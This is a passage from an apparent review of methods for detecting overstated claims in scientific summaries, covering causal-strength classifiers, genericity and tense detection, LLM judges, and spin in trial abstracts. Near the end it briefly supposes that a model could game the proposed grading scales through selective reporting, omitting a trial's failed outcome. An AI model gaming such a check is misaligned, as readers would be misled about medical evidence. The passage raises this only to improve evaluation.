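Expert labels are scarce, so Wright and Augenstein also developed a method that learns from few of them by turning the task into filling a blank. The prompt contains "Scientists claim" and the abstract's sentence, then "Reporters claim" and the release's sentence, and finally "The reporters claims are" followed by a gap. Words such as "wrong", "false" and "lies" count toward exaggeration, although an exaggerated claim can be true. Words such as "following" count toward equal strength, and words such as "preliminary" toward understatement. Several models learn from the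 few labeled examples and then label thousands of unlabeled pairs, from which a final model learns. In the full version, called MT-PET, the models are also trained to fill a blank about the strength of a single claim.

The table gives macro-F1 on the test pairs. The column headings give the number of labeled examples for the main task.

| Training method | Direct prediction, 100 pairs | Comparing levels, 200 sentences | Comparing levels, 4,500 sentences |
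|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Filling blanks, one task | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Filling blanks, both tasks (MT-PET) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

A program that always answered "same" would score about 0.25, so ordinary training on 100 pairs taught the model almost nothing. Comparing levels worked better, but the test was biased toward this method because the correct answers were derived from levels. The method can also give the right verdict even when both labels are wrong. For example, if the abstract is correlational and the release is causal, a program that labels them "no relation" and "conditional causal" still correctly judges the release to be stronger. The models did best when both claims were correlational and had the most trouble with causal claims, especially in telling "might prevent" from "prevents".

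The best program scored 0.64 on single sentences from releases and 0.65 on those from abstracts, far below the 0.88 that Yu and colleagues reported, even though it was trained mostly on sentences with their labels. It used a general language model instead of a biomedical one, which may account for part of the gap. The definitions of level 0 also differ. In the training sentences, "no relation" covers remarks that don't report a relation, such as suggestions for future research, while in the test labels it covers claims that two things are unrelated. A program that learned the first definition perfectly could therefore still lose points on the test.

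Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, report a more recent score of 0.89 for an updated BioBERT classifier. They merged conditional causal claims with correlational ones, so a change from "was associated with" to "might prevent" no longer counts as exaggeration. They also treat a whole conclusion as causal if any sentence in it is. Applying this rule to a source makes exaggeration harder to find, because if one sentence in the abstract is causal, no causal sentence in the summary counts as exaggeration.

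Wang and Yu say that trained classifiers still have advantages over ChatGPT. But the two comparisons they cite are from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer models, including GPT-4o, which Isch and colleagues used for labeling.

### Finding the matching sentence

All of these tests can be run only after someone has found the two sentences to compare. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, treats finding them as a separate step, identifying texts that discuss the same information before measuring how that information changed.

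An error in the first step can reverse the result of the second. Suppose the coffee paper also says that high blood pressure causes strokes and that the researchers did not ask what kind of coffee the nurses drank.

| Claim in the summary | Wrongly matched sentence in the source | Program's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee prevents stroke. (3) | High blood pressure causes strokes. (3) | Equal strength | Exaggeration |
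| Higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes. (1) | We did not ask what kind of coffee the nurses drank. (0) | Exaggeration | Equal strength |

*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPICED, a collection of 6,000 sentence pairs for training programs for matching. Each pair contains a sentence from a paper in medicine, biology, psychology or computer science and a sentence from a news story or tweet about that paper. People with a degree in the field rated how similar the information was in 3,600 pairs, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). The researchers labeled the other 2,400 automatically because the sentences were very similar or very different.

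Word overlap and shared topics are poor guides to these ratings. One news story reported that young adults who gained belly fat had started with much more of the sugar alcohol erythritol in their blood. A standard similarity program compared this with a sentence from the paper that said only that the erythritol results were consistent and biologically plausible, and scored the pair 0.88 out of 1. People gave the pair a 1. Another paper and news story both said that men with a first criminal record in adulthood had behaved antisocially since childhood. The program scored them 0.38, while people gave them 4.4.

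The next table shows how closely four programs' scores followed the human ratings.

| Program | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase detector | 0.24 |
| Entailment model | 0.36 |
| Sentence-similarity model | 0.73 |
| The same similarity model after training on SPICED | 0.76 |

The entailment model probably scored low partly because an exaggerated claim is about the same finding as its source but does not follow from it. A program that used entailment to find matches would tend to discard the pairs with exaggerated claims, which are the ones it was meant to find. Even the trained model did worse on tweets (0.66) than on news (0.79). AI summaries of a single abstract should be easier, because each sentence has only a handful of possible matches, but SPICED contains no AI summaries.

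A claim can get a high match score and still be unfaithful. The instructions allowed raters to give a 5 to two findings that differed in certainty or strength, and gave an example that paired "Overconsumption of sugar leads to diabetes" with a statement that a link is likely. Wright and colleagues nonetheless used the scores to conclude that organizations tweet about science more faithfully than verified users do. The scores support the narrower conclusion that the organizations' tweets stayed closer to the papers' content.

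The result also depends on which part of the paper the program compares with the summary. In 1.1 million pairs of sentences from papers and news, journalists tended to weaken findings from abstracts but exaggerate findings from sections on limitations. The journalists may have treated both alike, because researchers write cautiously about limitations and almost any other wording of the same finding will look stronger. Graders should therefore decide in advance which part of the paper to use, or the same summary could pass or fail depending on which sentence the program chooses.

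### Certainty as a separate scale

The four-level scale combines how causal a claim is with how certain it is, and these can move in opposite directions. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper that confidently reported a correlation between fathers talking about weight and adolescents dieting. The published account of that paper made the claim causal but less certain, saying that talking to kids about their weight "could" lead to eating disorders.

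The coffee claims can differ in the same two ways:

| Claim | Relation | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher coffee intake may be associated with fewer strokes. | Correlation | Low |
| Higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes. | Correlation | High |
| Coffee might prevent stroke. | Cause | Low |
| Coffee prevents stroke. | Cause | High |

The third claim is higher than the second on one property and lower on the other, so it isn't obviously stronger. This may be why readers do not consistently rank "might" above "associated with". A program could score each property on its own scale and call a summary exaggerated if it scores higher than the paper on at least one and lower on neither. It could report mixed cases separately.

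*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) presents a scale for certainty alone, applied both to whole sentences and to particular aspects of them. A writer may be unsure about a number ("approximately 50%"), about how far a finding extends ("mainly observed for") or about whether it holds at all ("possibly associated with"). A single rating would not show which of these doubts a summary had dropped. The labeled sentences are not paired, so a program trained on them still needs a separate step to match claims.

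Wright and colleagues used this certainty model on their news pairs and found that journalists tended to express less certainty than the abstracts did, as Pei and Jurgens had found. AI summaries of medical records err in the other direction by dropping hedges, so a program tuned to journalists' habits may work poorly on AI summaries.

### Four labels for each pair

Wührl and colleagues collected separate labels for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. They took 800 closely matched pairs from SPICED and recruited annotators with a degree in the relevant field. In a pilot, annotators who labeled all four properties at once rarely agreed, so each property became its own task:

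- For causality, annotators chose between causation, correlation, an explicit statement that there is no relation, and no mention of one.
- For certainty, they rated each finding on four levels.
- For generality, they saw both versions and picked the more general one, or neither.
- For sensationalism, they saw four findings at a time and picked the most and the least sensational.

A program has to compare the generality of two claims directly, rather than score each one separately, because some populations can't be ranked by breadth. "Adults" is broader than "nurses", but neither "nurses" nor "people with diabetes" includes the other.

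Agreement between annotators was low even with separate tasks. Kappa was 0.21 for causality and 0.20 for both certainty and generality, compared with 0.98 in the 2019 study of abstracts. In that study, two team members worked from lists of typical words, whereas these annotators, like Haber and colleagues' reviewers, had to judge what each sentence meant.

With labels this noisy, many apparent changes may be disagreements between annotators. In the final labels, the causal relation changed in 54% of findings and the level of certainty changed in 60%. Certainty rose in 33% of pairs, so it fell in about 27%. Random errors would produce roughly equal numbers of rises and falls, so this is weak evidence that reports overstate certainty. The evidence on generality is stronger, since tweets were more general than the paper in 67% of pairs and less general in 17%. For news, the figures were 43%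 and 29%.

A larger automatic analysis casts more doubt on the 54%. Wührl and colleagues ran their best models on 35,150 findings paired with news reports, and the vast majority kept the same causal relation. A program may find fewer changes because it repeats its mistakes. If it misreads a phrase in the paper, it will probably misread the same phrase in the news story, and the two labels will still match. This consistency helps in comparing claims, but it could also hide real changes.

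The next table compares SciBERT, a small model trained on scientific papers and then on these labels, with the best of three general models that received the annotators' instructions and examples. The scores are macro-F1, except those for sensationalism, which are correlations.

| Property | SciBERT after training | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Certainty | 0.53 | 0.30 |
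| Generality | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Sensationalism | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The prompted models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, all now obsolete, so the right-hand column doesn't show what current models can do. A better model would still be scored against the same labels, and if two people with a degree in the field disagree about whether a sentence states a cause, no program can match both of them.

### Comparing a claim with the evidence

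Two systems from 2026 compare a claim with research results instead of with another wording. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. For each claim, the system searches the rest of the paper for relevant sentences, tables and figures, then scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated).

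This method could catch an exaggeration that a summary copies from the abstract, which a comparison of wordings would miss because f(t) = f(s). The score therefore reflects both the quality of the source and the faithfulness of the summary, and a grader would have to separate the two. James and colleagues tested the system only on researchers' own claims, not on summaries.

Eight language models supplied the reference scores, sometimes with the paper's peer reviews as extra context. Two people with PhD-level expertise rated 30 of the claims, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.62). The researchers then measured how closely other models agreed with the reference scores, where 1 means identical scores. GPT-5-mini scored 0.49, DeepSeek-R1 0.46 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.36. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.32 to 0.58 after training on the reference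 scores. Some of that gain may come from imitating the eight models, one of which was a larger version of Qwen3-VL, rather than from assessing more accurately what the evidence supports.

In a small demonstration, James and colleagues kept the evidence the same and reworded one claim about how a language model's representations of sentences shift during training. A version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and one that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85. The versions also differed in what they asserted, so the demonstration does not isolate the effect of the verb.

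*CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) tested a similar judgment on groups of related papers. In the pilot, people labeled the support for 96 conclusions drawn from 16 groups, rating 61 as moderate and 35 as weak. The CalBrief program identifies what kind of evidence each paper offers, looks for gaps, and then applies fixed rules to rate the support. It was far too cautious, recognizing only 2 of the 61 moderately supported conclusions. It gave the correct label in 3% of all cases, while always answering "moderate" would have been right in 64%.

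Much of this caution came from the choice of labels. Besides "moderate" and "weak", the program could answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", neither of which was ever the correct answer. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash the same conclusions without the program's rules. The models' average macro-F1 fell from 0.53 with two labels to 0.22 with all four. Part of the fall came from the scoring, which gave a model no credit for answering "uncertain" about a weakly supported conclusion. When the researchers counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best result rose to 0.65, above its 0.56 with two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash did not improve on their two-label results.

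The fixed rules also introduced an error by treating narrow claims as poorly supported. "Among 412 nurses, higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes" covers few people, but the study supports it directly. By CalBrief's logic, the claim would lose marks because nobody had studied other groups, even though it is only about these nurses. The human labelers followed a rule of never marking a conclusion down for staying within the limits of its evidence.

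## Can a program recognise generic and past-tense claims?

A program that compares only causal strength gives "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes" and "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" the same score. To distinguish them, it has to find the verb that states the result and label its tense, which is mostly a matter of grammar. It is harder to tell whether "coffee drinkers" means everyone who drinks coffee or only those in the study.

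### Finding the tense of a result

A parser is a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which. In "coffee reduced strokes", both nouns depend on "reduced", so it is at the top of the structure. *Situation entity types* (Friedrich, Palmer and Pinkal, 2016) defines the main verb as the highest verb that is not an auxiliary. In "John has kissed Joe", the main verb is "kissed". The paper's program then applies rules to the parts of speech to determine the verb's tense and whether it is active or passive.

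In sentences about research, the highest verb often isn't the one that states the result.

| Sentence | Highest verb | Tense of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The study shows that coffee reduced strokes. | shows | Past ("reduced") |
| The study showed that coffee reduces strokes. | showed | Present ("reduces") |
| These results suggest coffee reduces strokes. | suggest | Present ("reduces") |
| Strokes are reduced by coffee. | reduced | Present ("are") |
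| Coffee was found to reduce strokes. | found | None ("to reduce") |
| Fewer strokes in coffee drinkers | none | None |

A rule that used the tense of the highest verb would wrongly flag the first sentence as a tense shift. It would also accept the second sentence, although the finding is in the present tense. It would label the third correctly, but only because both verbs are in the present. A better rule has a list of reporting verbs, such as "show", "suggest" and "find". When the highest verb is on the list, the program uses the verb of the clause that depends on it instead. It should find this clause from the parse, since a search for the word "that" would fail on the third sentence. It should also record the reporting verb, because "suggest" is a hedge and "show" is not.

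Passives are confusing because "reduced" looks like a past tense in "strokes are reduced". For *MGen*, a collection of generics from web pages and academic papers, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) built a program that takes the tense from the auxiliary, which in this example is "are". The same rule distinguishes "was associated with" from "is associated with".

In "coffee was found to reduce strokes", the past tense refers to the discovery rather than the effect, so "no tense" is a safer label than "past". Headlines without a verb also need this label. Headlines with a verb can still be ambiguous, as in "statins cut heart attacks", which could be past or present. Headline writers also use the present tense for single past events, as in "Court rejects appeal", so a present-tense headline is weaker evidence of a broader claim than a present-tense sentence in a summary.

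### Why genericity depends on context

English has no word or ending that marks a generic. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four forms the subject can take: "potatoes", "a potato", "the potato" and "potato" as a mass noun. All four also occur in sentences about particular things. *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales* (2024) describes genericity as present in all languages but explicitly marked in none.

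Generic claims most often use a bare plural, a plural noun without an article, but not every bare plural is generic. "Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" is generic, but "coffee drinkers are waiting in the lobby" is about particular people. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues give the example "blue arrows indicate acceleration", which in a research paper would usually be about the arrows in one figure.

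A program sometimes needs the previous sentence to tell whether a claim is generic. *Discourse-sensitive Automatic Identification of Generic Expressions* (Friedrich and Pinkal, 2015) quotes a description of twigs that "are green and turn dark brown". This could be about one tree, but the sentence before it is about sugar maples in general, so the twigs are those of any sugar maple. Similarly, "patients had fewer strokes" is about a trial's participants if the previous sentence describes the trial.

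### The first classifiers

In 2006, Sangweon Suh tested a rule that identified generics by looking for bare plurals. Only 28.9% of the phrases it picked out were generic according to human annotators, as Reiter and Frank (2010) report in *Identifying Generic Noun Phrases*. They replaced the rule with a statistical classifier that combined many clues, including the article, the verb and its tense. They used 40,106 noun phrases from news texts, 13.2% of which annotators had marked as generic. The best version found 65% of the generic phrases, but only 46% of the phrases it flagged were generic, for an F1 score of 0.54.

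Some of these errors may come from the labels. Friedrich and Pinkal object that the annotation guidelines in effect defined "generic" as "not specific", so annotators also marked phrases in hypothetical and negated sentences. For their own dataset, three annotators labeled 10,355 clauses from 102 Wikipedia articles, judging the subject and the whole clause separately. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for subjects and 0.73 for clauses. Friedrich and Pinkal's program also used the labels of neighboring clauses, which raised its accuracy by about three percentage points, to 79% for subjects and 81% for clauses. A version of Reiter and Frank's classifier reached 72% and 74% on the same data.

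The separate labels are useful because a clause can describe a single past event even though its subject is a kind, as in "dinosaurs died out". Only about 6% of the clauses were of this type, and the program recognised them poorly (F1 0.33). Classifiers like this may therefore be least reliable when a summary keeps the past tense but replaces the sample with a general subject, for example by changing "the nurses had fewer strokes" to "coffee drinkers had fewer strokes".

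Friedrich, Palmer and Pinkal extended the work to about 40,000 clauses from 13 genres and sorted them into seven types.

| Clause type | Example | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| State | The colonel owns the farm. | 0.67 |
| Event | John won the race. | 0.74 |
| Report | "...", said Obama. | 0.80 |
| Generic sentence | The lion has a bushy tail. | 0.68 |
| Generalizing sentence | Mary often fed the cat last year. | 0.43 |
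| Question | Who wants to come? | 0.91 |
| Imperative | Hand me the pen! | 0.94 |

Their program assigned the right type to up to 76% of clauses. Annotators had the most trouble with generalizing sentences, which describe what particular individuals regularly do. "The nurses who drink coffee sleep less" would be a generalizing sentence, so people may disagree about present-tense findings that still refer to the sample. Direct commands such as "drink coffee" are much easier to recognize, but advice with "must" or "should" is less clear. For example, one annotator labeled "You must never confuse faith" as an imperative and another as a generic.

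### From yes-or-no labels to graded ones

*Decomposing Generalization* (Govindarajan, Van Durme and White, 2019) argues that many phrases don't fit a single category. In "I will manage client expectations", for example, the expectations could be those of particular clients or of clients in general. Annotators therefore answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase refers to something particular, to a kind or to something abstract, and could answer yes to more than one. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the answers and ratings into a graded score for each property. Annotators answered different questions about verbs, such as whether they describe a particular event.

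Annotators agreed much more when they were confident. On whether a phrase referred to something particular, the estimated kappa was 0.21 when at least one annotator had the lowest confidence and 0.77 when both had the highest. On whether it referred to a kind, kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.51. The annotators therefore often knew which cases were doubtful, and a grading scheme could use their confidence to set those cases aside. But when both had the highest confidence, they still often disagreed about what counts as a kind.

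The graded scores were hard to predict. The best programs' predictions correlated with the scores at 0.59 for "particular" and 0.49 for "kind". Their average error was only 17% and 14% lower, respectively, than that from always guessing the middle value. These programs are older than today's language models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

Graded scores suit claim pairs because a summary can make a phrase more general without making it a clear generic. For example, "nurses in the study", "nurses" and "health workers" could get increasingly high scores for "kind". The 2024 scheme continues this approach with scales for inclusiveness and abstractness, but its pilot covered only 324 sentences.

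### Is there a classifier for scientific text?

Nobody seems to have published a genericity classifier trained specifically on research findings. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) write that no widely accessible models measure linguistic generalization, so researchers have to devise their own methods. They label how general the claims are in 527 million Reddit posts, which are very different from abstracts.

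*MGen* comes closest, since about a million of its 4.1 million sentences are from academic sources. The program first keeps sentences with a plural subject near the beginning and a present-tense verb. A small language model, RoBERTa, then scores how likely each sentence is to be generic. It had an F1 score above 0.97 on a test set in which GPT-4 had written the non-generic sentences. In a more realistic check, two people labeled 300 sentences from the finished collection. On average, they considered 87% generic, 5% particular and 8% unclear, and they agreed on 82%.

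This check shows that most of what the program keeps is generic, but not how many generics it misses. The 300 sentences came from a mix of web pages and papers, so the result may not hold for papers alone. Only 371 of the 4,910 training sentences came from the texts the researchers searched.

The program would also miss many claims that matter in summaries. It would reject "coffee prevents stroke" because "coffee" is singular. It is designed to skip generics inside "that" clauses, so it would miss the finding in "the study shows that coffee drinkers have fewer strokes". And RoBERTa processes only one sentence at a time, so it can't use the context that Friedrich and Pinkal found helpful. These limits make sense for collecting clear examples of generics, but a grader has to label whatever sentences the summary contains.

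### Language models as judges of generics

A language model can read the whole summary, but it may confuse a generic with a statement about every member of a kind. People do this too. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" in about half of trials, and in almost 20% even after judging that male ducks do not lay eggs.

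Allaway and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 for the same mistake. In the main test, they gave the models 10,488 generics about animals, such as "birds can fly", and asked for the five best quantifiers to put in front of each. They counted an answer as overgeneralization if it included "all" or "every". In a second test, they asked every model except GPT-3 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 of the generics. They counted a model as overgeneralizing if it accepted both "all birds can fly" and an exception, such as "penguins cannot fly".

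The models overgeneralized from under 10% to over 90% of generics, depending on the model and test. The main test probably exaggerates the problem, since a model that ranks "most" first and "all" fifth still counts as overgeneralizing. The yes-or-no test is stricter because a model must give two incompatible answers to count. Mentioning an exception in the main test made GPT-4 overgeneralize much less, but made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 overgeneralize more. All four models are now obsolete, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

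A judge with this habit could make errors in both directions:

| Source | Summary | If the judge treats generics as "all" statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statins reduce heart attacks. | All statins reduce heart attacks. | It misses an exaggeration, because the two claims seem equal. |
| Nearly all the patients improved. | Patients improve. | It overstates the change, because "patients improve" seems to allow no exceptions. |

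If the source and the summary contain the same generic, the habit does no harm, because the judge misreads both in the same way.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, to rate how acceptable generics were, how common each feature was within the kind, how well it distinguished that kind from others, and whether the statement was accurate. The models combined commonness and distinctiveness much as people do, but their acceptability ratings depended most on whether they rated the statement as accurate. A model asked whether "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" is an acceptable summary might therefore approve it because other studies support it, which would measure factuality even if the developer wanted to measure faithfulness.

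The study measured whether models accept generics, not whether they can recognize them. A model might correctly label "coffee drinkers" as a kind even if background information about coffee affects whether it accepts the claim. Asking narrow questions about wording is therefore probably safer than asking for an overall verdict, especially since the chatbots surveyed in *Generics in science communication* rated generics as more credible than laypeople did.

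### Checking one claim pair

A program or a model judge could compare a finding in the summary with its source in five steps:

1. Find the clause that states the result. If the main verb is a reporting verb, such as "shows", move to the clause that depends on it.
2. Label the tense of the result as past, present or none, using the auxiliary if there is one.
3. Find the people the claim covers. Label them as a particular group if the sentence contains "the", "these", a number or a limiting phrase such as "among 412 nurses". Otherwise, label them as a kind.
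4. Record any quantifier, such as "most", and any hedge, such as "may" or "suggest".
5. Compare the labels with those of the source. Flag a change from past to present, a change from a particular group to a kind, and any lost quantifier or hedge.

The source sentence, "Among 412 nurses followed for six years, higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes", is in the past tense, refers to a particular group of people, and has no quantifier or hedge. Its grammatical subject is "higher coffee intake", so a program that labeled only subjects, as Friedrich and Pinkal's does, would overlook the nurses. The third step therefore looks for the people rather than the subject.

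| Summary | Tense | People | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study shows that the nurses who drank more coffee had fewer strokes. | Past | Particular group | None |
| These results suggest coffee drinkers have fewer strokes. | Present | Kind | Tense, people |
| Researchers followed 412 nurses for six years. Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes. | Past | Kind | People |

The first two verdicts are right. The program would also record "suggest" in the second summary as an added hedge, which makes the claim less certain than the source's, although it is broader. The third verdict is wrong. The coffee drinkers are clearly those among the 412 nurses, but the program checked only the sentence with the result.

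A rule that carries the nurses over from the previous sentence would fix this, but, as with species, it fails when a summary mentions more than one study. A language model could probably handle both kinds of summary if it saw the whole text. It should also be able to answer "unclear" and leave the pair to a person, since even Govindarajan and colleagues' annotators agreed little more often than chance on the cases they were unsure about.

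## Would these categories work as a grading scheme?

A program or a person can compare the tense, population and causal strength of a single claim in a paper with those of the matching claim in its summary. A grading scheme has to combine these comparisons for the whole summary without one kind of change hiding another. The strongest version would use five separate scales.

| Scale | What the grader compares |
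|---|---|
| Tense | Past or present |
| Genericity | The individuals studied, a quantified group ("most nurses"), or a whole kind with no quantifier |
| Causal strength | No relation; "associated with", "linked to" or "might prevent"; "can prevent"; "prevents" |
| Population | Whether the summary's population is narrower than the source's, the same, broader or missing |
| Advice | None, implicit or explicit |

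"Might prevent" shares a level with "associated with" because readers don't consistently rank one above the other. Genericity and population are separate because "nurses who drink more coffee have fewer strokes" extends the finding from 412 nurses to nurses in general, but not to other people.

For each claim pair, the grader marks each scale "up" if the summary is broader or stronger than the source, "down" if it is narrower or weaker, and "same" otherwise. Omitting the population counts as "up". Wührl and colleagues have already used separate labels for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism.

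### Scoring an invented summary

Suppose the abstract of the coffee study reports three findings:

> Among 412 nurses followed for six years, higher coffee intake was associated with fewer strokes. The nurses who drank more coffee also slept less. In a randomized experiment on 30 mice, caffeine reduced brain damage after a stroke.

An AI summarizes them like this:

> Coffee prevents strokes in adults. The nurses who drink more coffee also sleep less. In the 30 mice, caffeine was linked to less brain damage after a stroke. Adults should drink coffee every day.

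| Claim in the summary | Tense | Genericity | Causal strength | Population | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee prevents strokes in adults. | Up | Up | Up | Up | Same |
| The nurses who drink more coffee also sleep less. | Up | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| In the 30 mice, caffeine was linked to less brain damage after a stroke. | Same | Same | Down | Same | Same |
| Adults should drink coffee every day. | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Up | Up |

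The grader compares the recommendation with the finding about strokes, but scores it only for population and advice. Advice normally implies a present-tense causal claim about a kind of person, so also scoring the recommendation for tense, generic wording and causation would penalize the same change more than once.

Three of the four claims exaggerate on at least one scale. On causal strength, the summary has one "up" and one "down", so a grader who subtracted one from the other would give it zero, although it got both causal claims wrong. This happened to Claude 2 in the 2025 test, where it broadened 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13. Peters and Chin-Yee list its overall overgeneralization as 0.

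### Harmless changes and different genres

Some changes the scheme flags are harmless. If dozens of studies had found the same pattern, "higher coffee intake is associated with fewer strokes" would be a sensible way to report it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be warranted, and point out that the public wants to know what results mean for them now.

The best reply is that an "up" records a change, not a fault. A summary can also avoid the mark by reporting what this study found and then adding that other studies found the same. But a developer who trains a model to lower its score treats every mark as a fault, so the reply works only if harmless changes count for little in the score. The obvious one to give little weight is a change of tense alone, as in the claim about sleep, because lay readers seem to conclude little from it.

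Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee shouldn't have compared summaries with abstracts, which are deliberately brief and cautious, because readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. Some broadening may therefore be appropriate, and researchers often do it in their own discussion sections. On this view, the 2025 study measured how closely summaries followed a text, which doesn't distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

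Two findings weaken the objection. The experts at *Journal Watch* summarized articles for doctors without clearly broadening the claims, so such summaries don't have to be broader than their sources. Discussion sections may also be more cautious than Grawitch assumes, since Thelwall found that their claims were often weaker than those in abstracts, although the ratings covered the strength of claims and not their breadth.

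Grawitch is right that a raw score means little unless graders know what is normal for the genre. They could apply the same scales to good human summaries written for the same readers, then report how far the model's rates differ from the human ones.

### Counting one error twice

In Peters and Chin-Yee's scheme, every generic was also a present-tense claim. The five scales avoid this overlap by basing genericity on the people described, regardless of tense. "Coffee drinkers had fewer strokes" would get an "up" for genericity but not for tense.

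The scales will still tend to move together. "Coffee prevents strokes in adults" gets four marks for what a reader would see as one overstatement. If the grader added up the marks, this sentence would count as much as four claims that each changed only the tense. A better main figure is the share of claims with at least one "up", followed by the rate for each scale. For the invented summary, that share is three in four, or two in four if a lone change of tense doesn't count.

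Researchers could also check how often each mark occurs alone. If the genericity score almost never rose unless the population score rose too, one of those scales would be redundant.

### What the five scales miss

Suppose the nurses who drank more coffee had 10% fewer strokes, but the summary gives the figure as 90%. A grader would mark every scale "same". An invented finding about heart attacks would get no score, because the source has no matching claim. The scheme therefore needs to be used with a general test of faithfulness and a comparison of numbers.

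Omitted harms are harder to catch, since the grader has to search the source for what the summary left out. Evidence from hospital records suggests that such gaps are common. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a program that lists possible omissions. Two clinicians checked its top ten candidates for each of 25 AI summaries of hospital stays, and both confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries. When a system based on GPT-5-mini proposed the candidates instead, both did so for only 12 summaries.

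A judge's instructions also affect whether it catches omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined a judge for clinical notes whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. Deleting this rule did not help, and the judge improved only when it was explicitly told to flag clinically significant omissions. A summary of research has to leave out most of the paper, so its judge would need an even more specific list of what to check for, such as serious side effects and the result of the study's main test.

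A model could also learn to score well without summarizing faithfully. Writing everything in the past tense would work on only one of the five scales, and replacing every causal verb with "was linked to" would produce "down" marks on randomized trials. Selective reporting, which some researchers use in their own abstracts, would work better. Suppose a drug failed to prevent strokes, but the patients who took it slept better. A summary that said only "The patients who took the drug slept better" would get a perfect score on every scale and leave readers with the wrong impression of the trial.

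### When the source itself overclaims

Spin is reporting by a study's own authors that makes its results look better than they are. By one estimate, it appears in about 60% of the abstracts of clinical trials that fail on their primary outcome, the result the researchers chose in advance as the main test. A later review, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. Twenty used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging", and 12 emphasized secondary outcomes. None of the five scales measures either practice.

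A faithful summary repeats any spin in its source. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from abstract to news. Seventeen of the abstracts contained spin, and 16 of those led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Only three of the other 24 led to press releases that contained spin.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how spin affects language models. The study used 30 abstracts that presented a cancer treatment favorably even though the trial had found no significant benefit on any primary outcome. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin. For example, the conclusion of one original described a breast cancer treatment as "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewritten conclusion described it as "not more effective".

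The 22 models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin in 67% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right in 97%. When the models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10, their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the versions with spin. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, in which cancer researchers' ratings rose by only 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Even the models that were good at detecting spin reacted to it more strongly than the experts.

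Part of the models' reaction was reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract could contain different facts. The rewritten breast cancer abstract added the death rates and another nonsignificant result, so anyone who read only the original saw fewer unfavorable results. But the experts faced the same difference in facts and were influenced much less.

Yun and colleagues then had all 22 models summarize the abstracts in plain language for a fifth grader. Three models rated the summaries, and they scored the benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary was based on a spun abstract. The size of the gap depended mainly on which model rated the summary, not on which model wrote it. The researchers did not test lay readers, and they say it is unclear whether the summaries amplified the spin or only preserved it. If they only preserved it, a grader who checked the summaries against the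 abstracts would find nothing wrong.

Some prompts made the ratings less sensitive to spin. The gap fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points when a model had to look for spin and then rate the benefit in the same answer, to 1.94 when it was told whether the abstract contained spin, and to 2.59 when it was given its own earlier verdict. On 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, the initial gap was smaller (1.99), and giving the model its own verdict made no difference (2.00). Yun and colleagues tried these prompts on ratings, not summaries, so it is unclear whether a model that looked for spin first would write a better summary.

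### Using a model to find spin

*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) uses a less direct method, based on the idea that a clear conclusion should let a reader work out whether the trial succeeded. If a model classifies a trial as successful from the conclusion alone, but correctly classifies it as failed from the whole abstract, the conclusion may contain spin.

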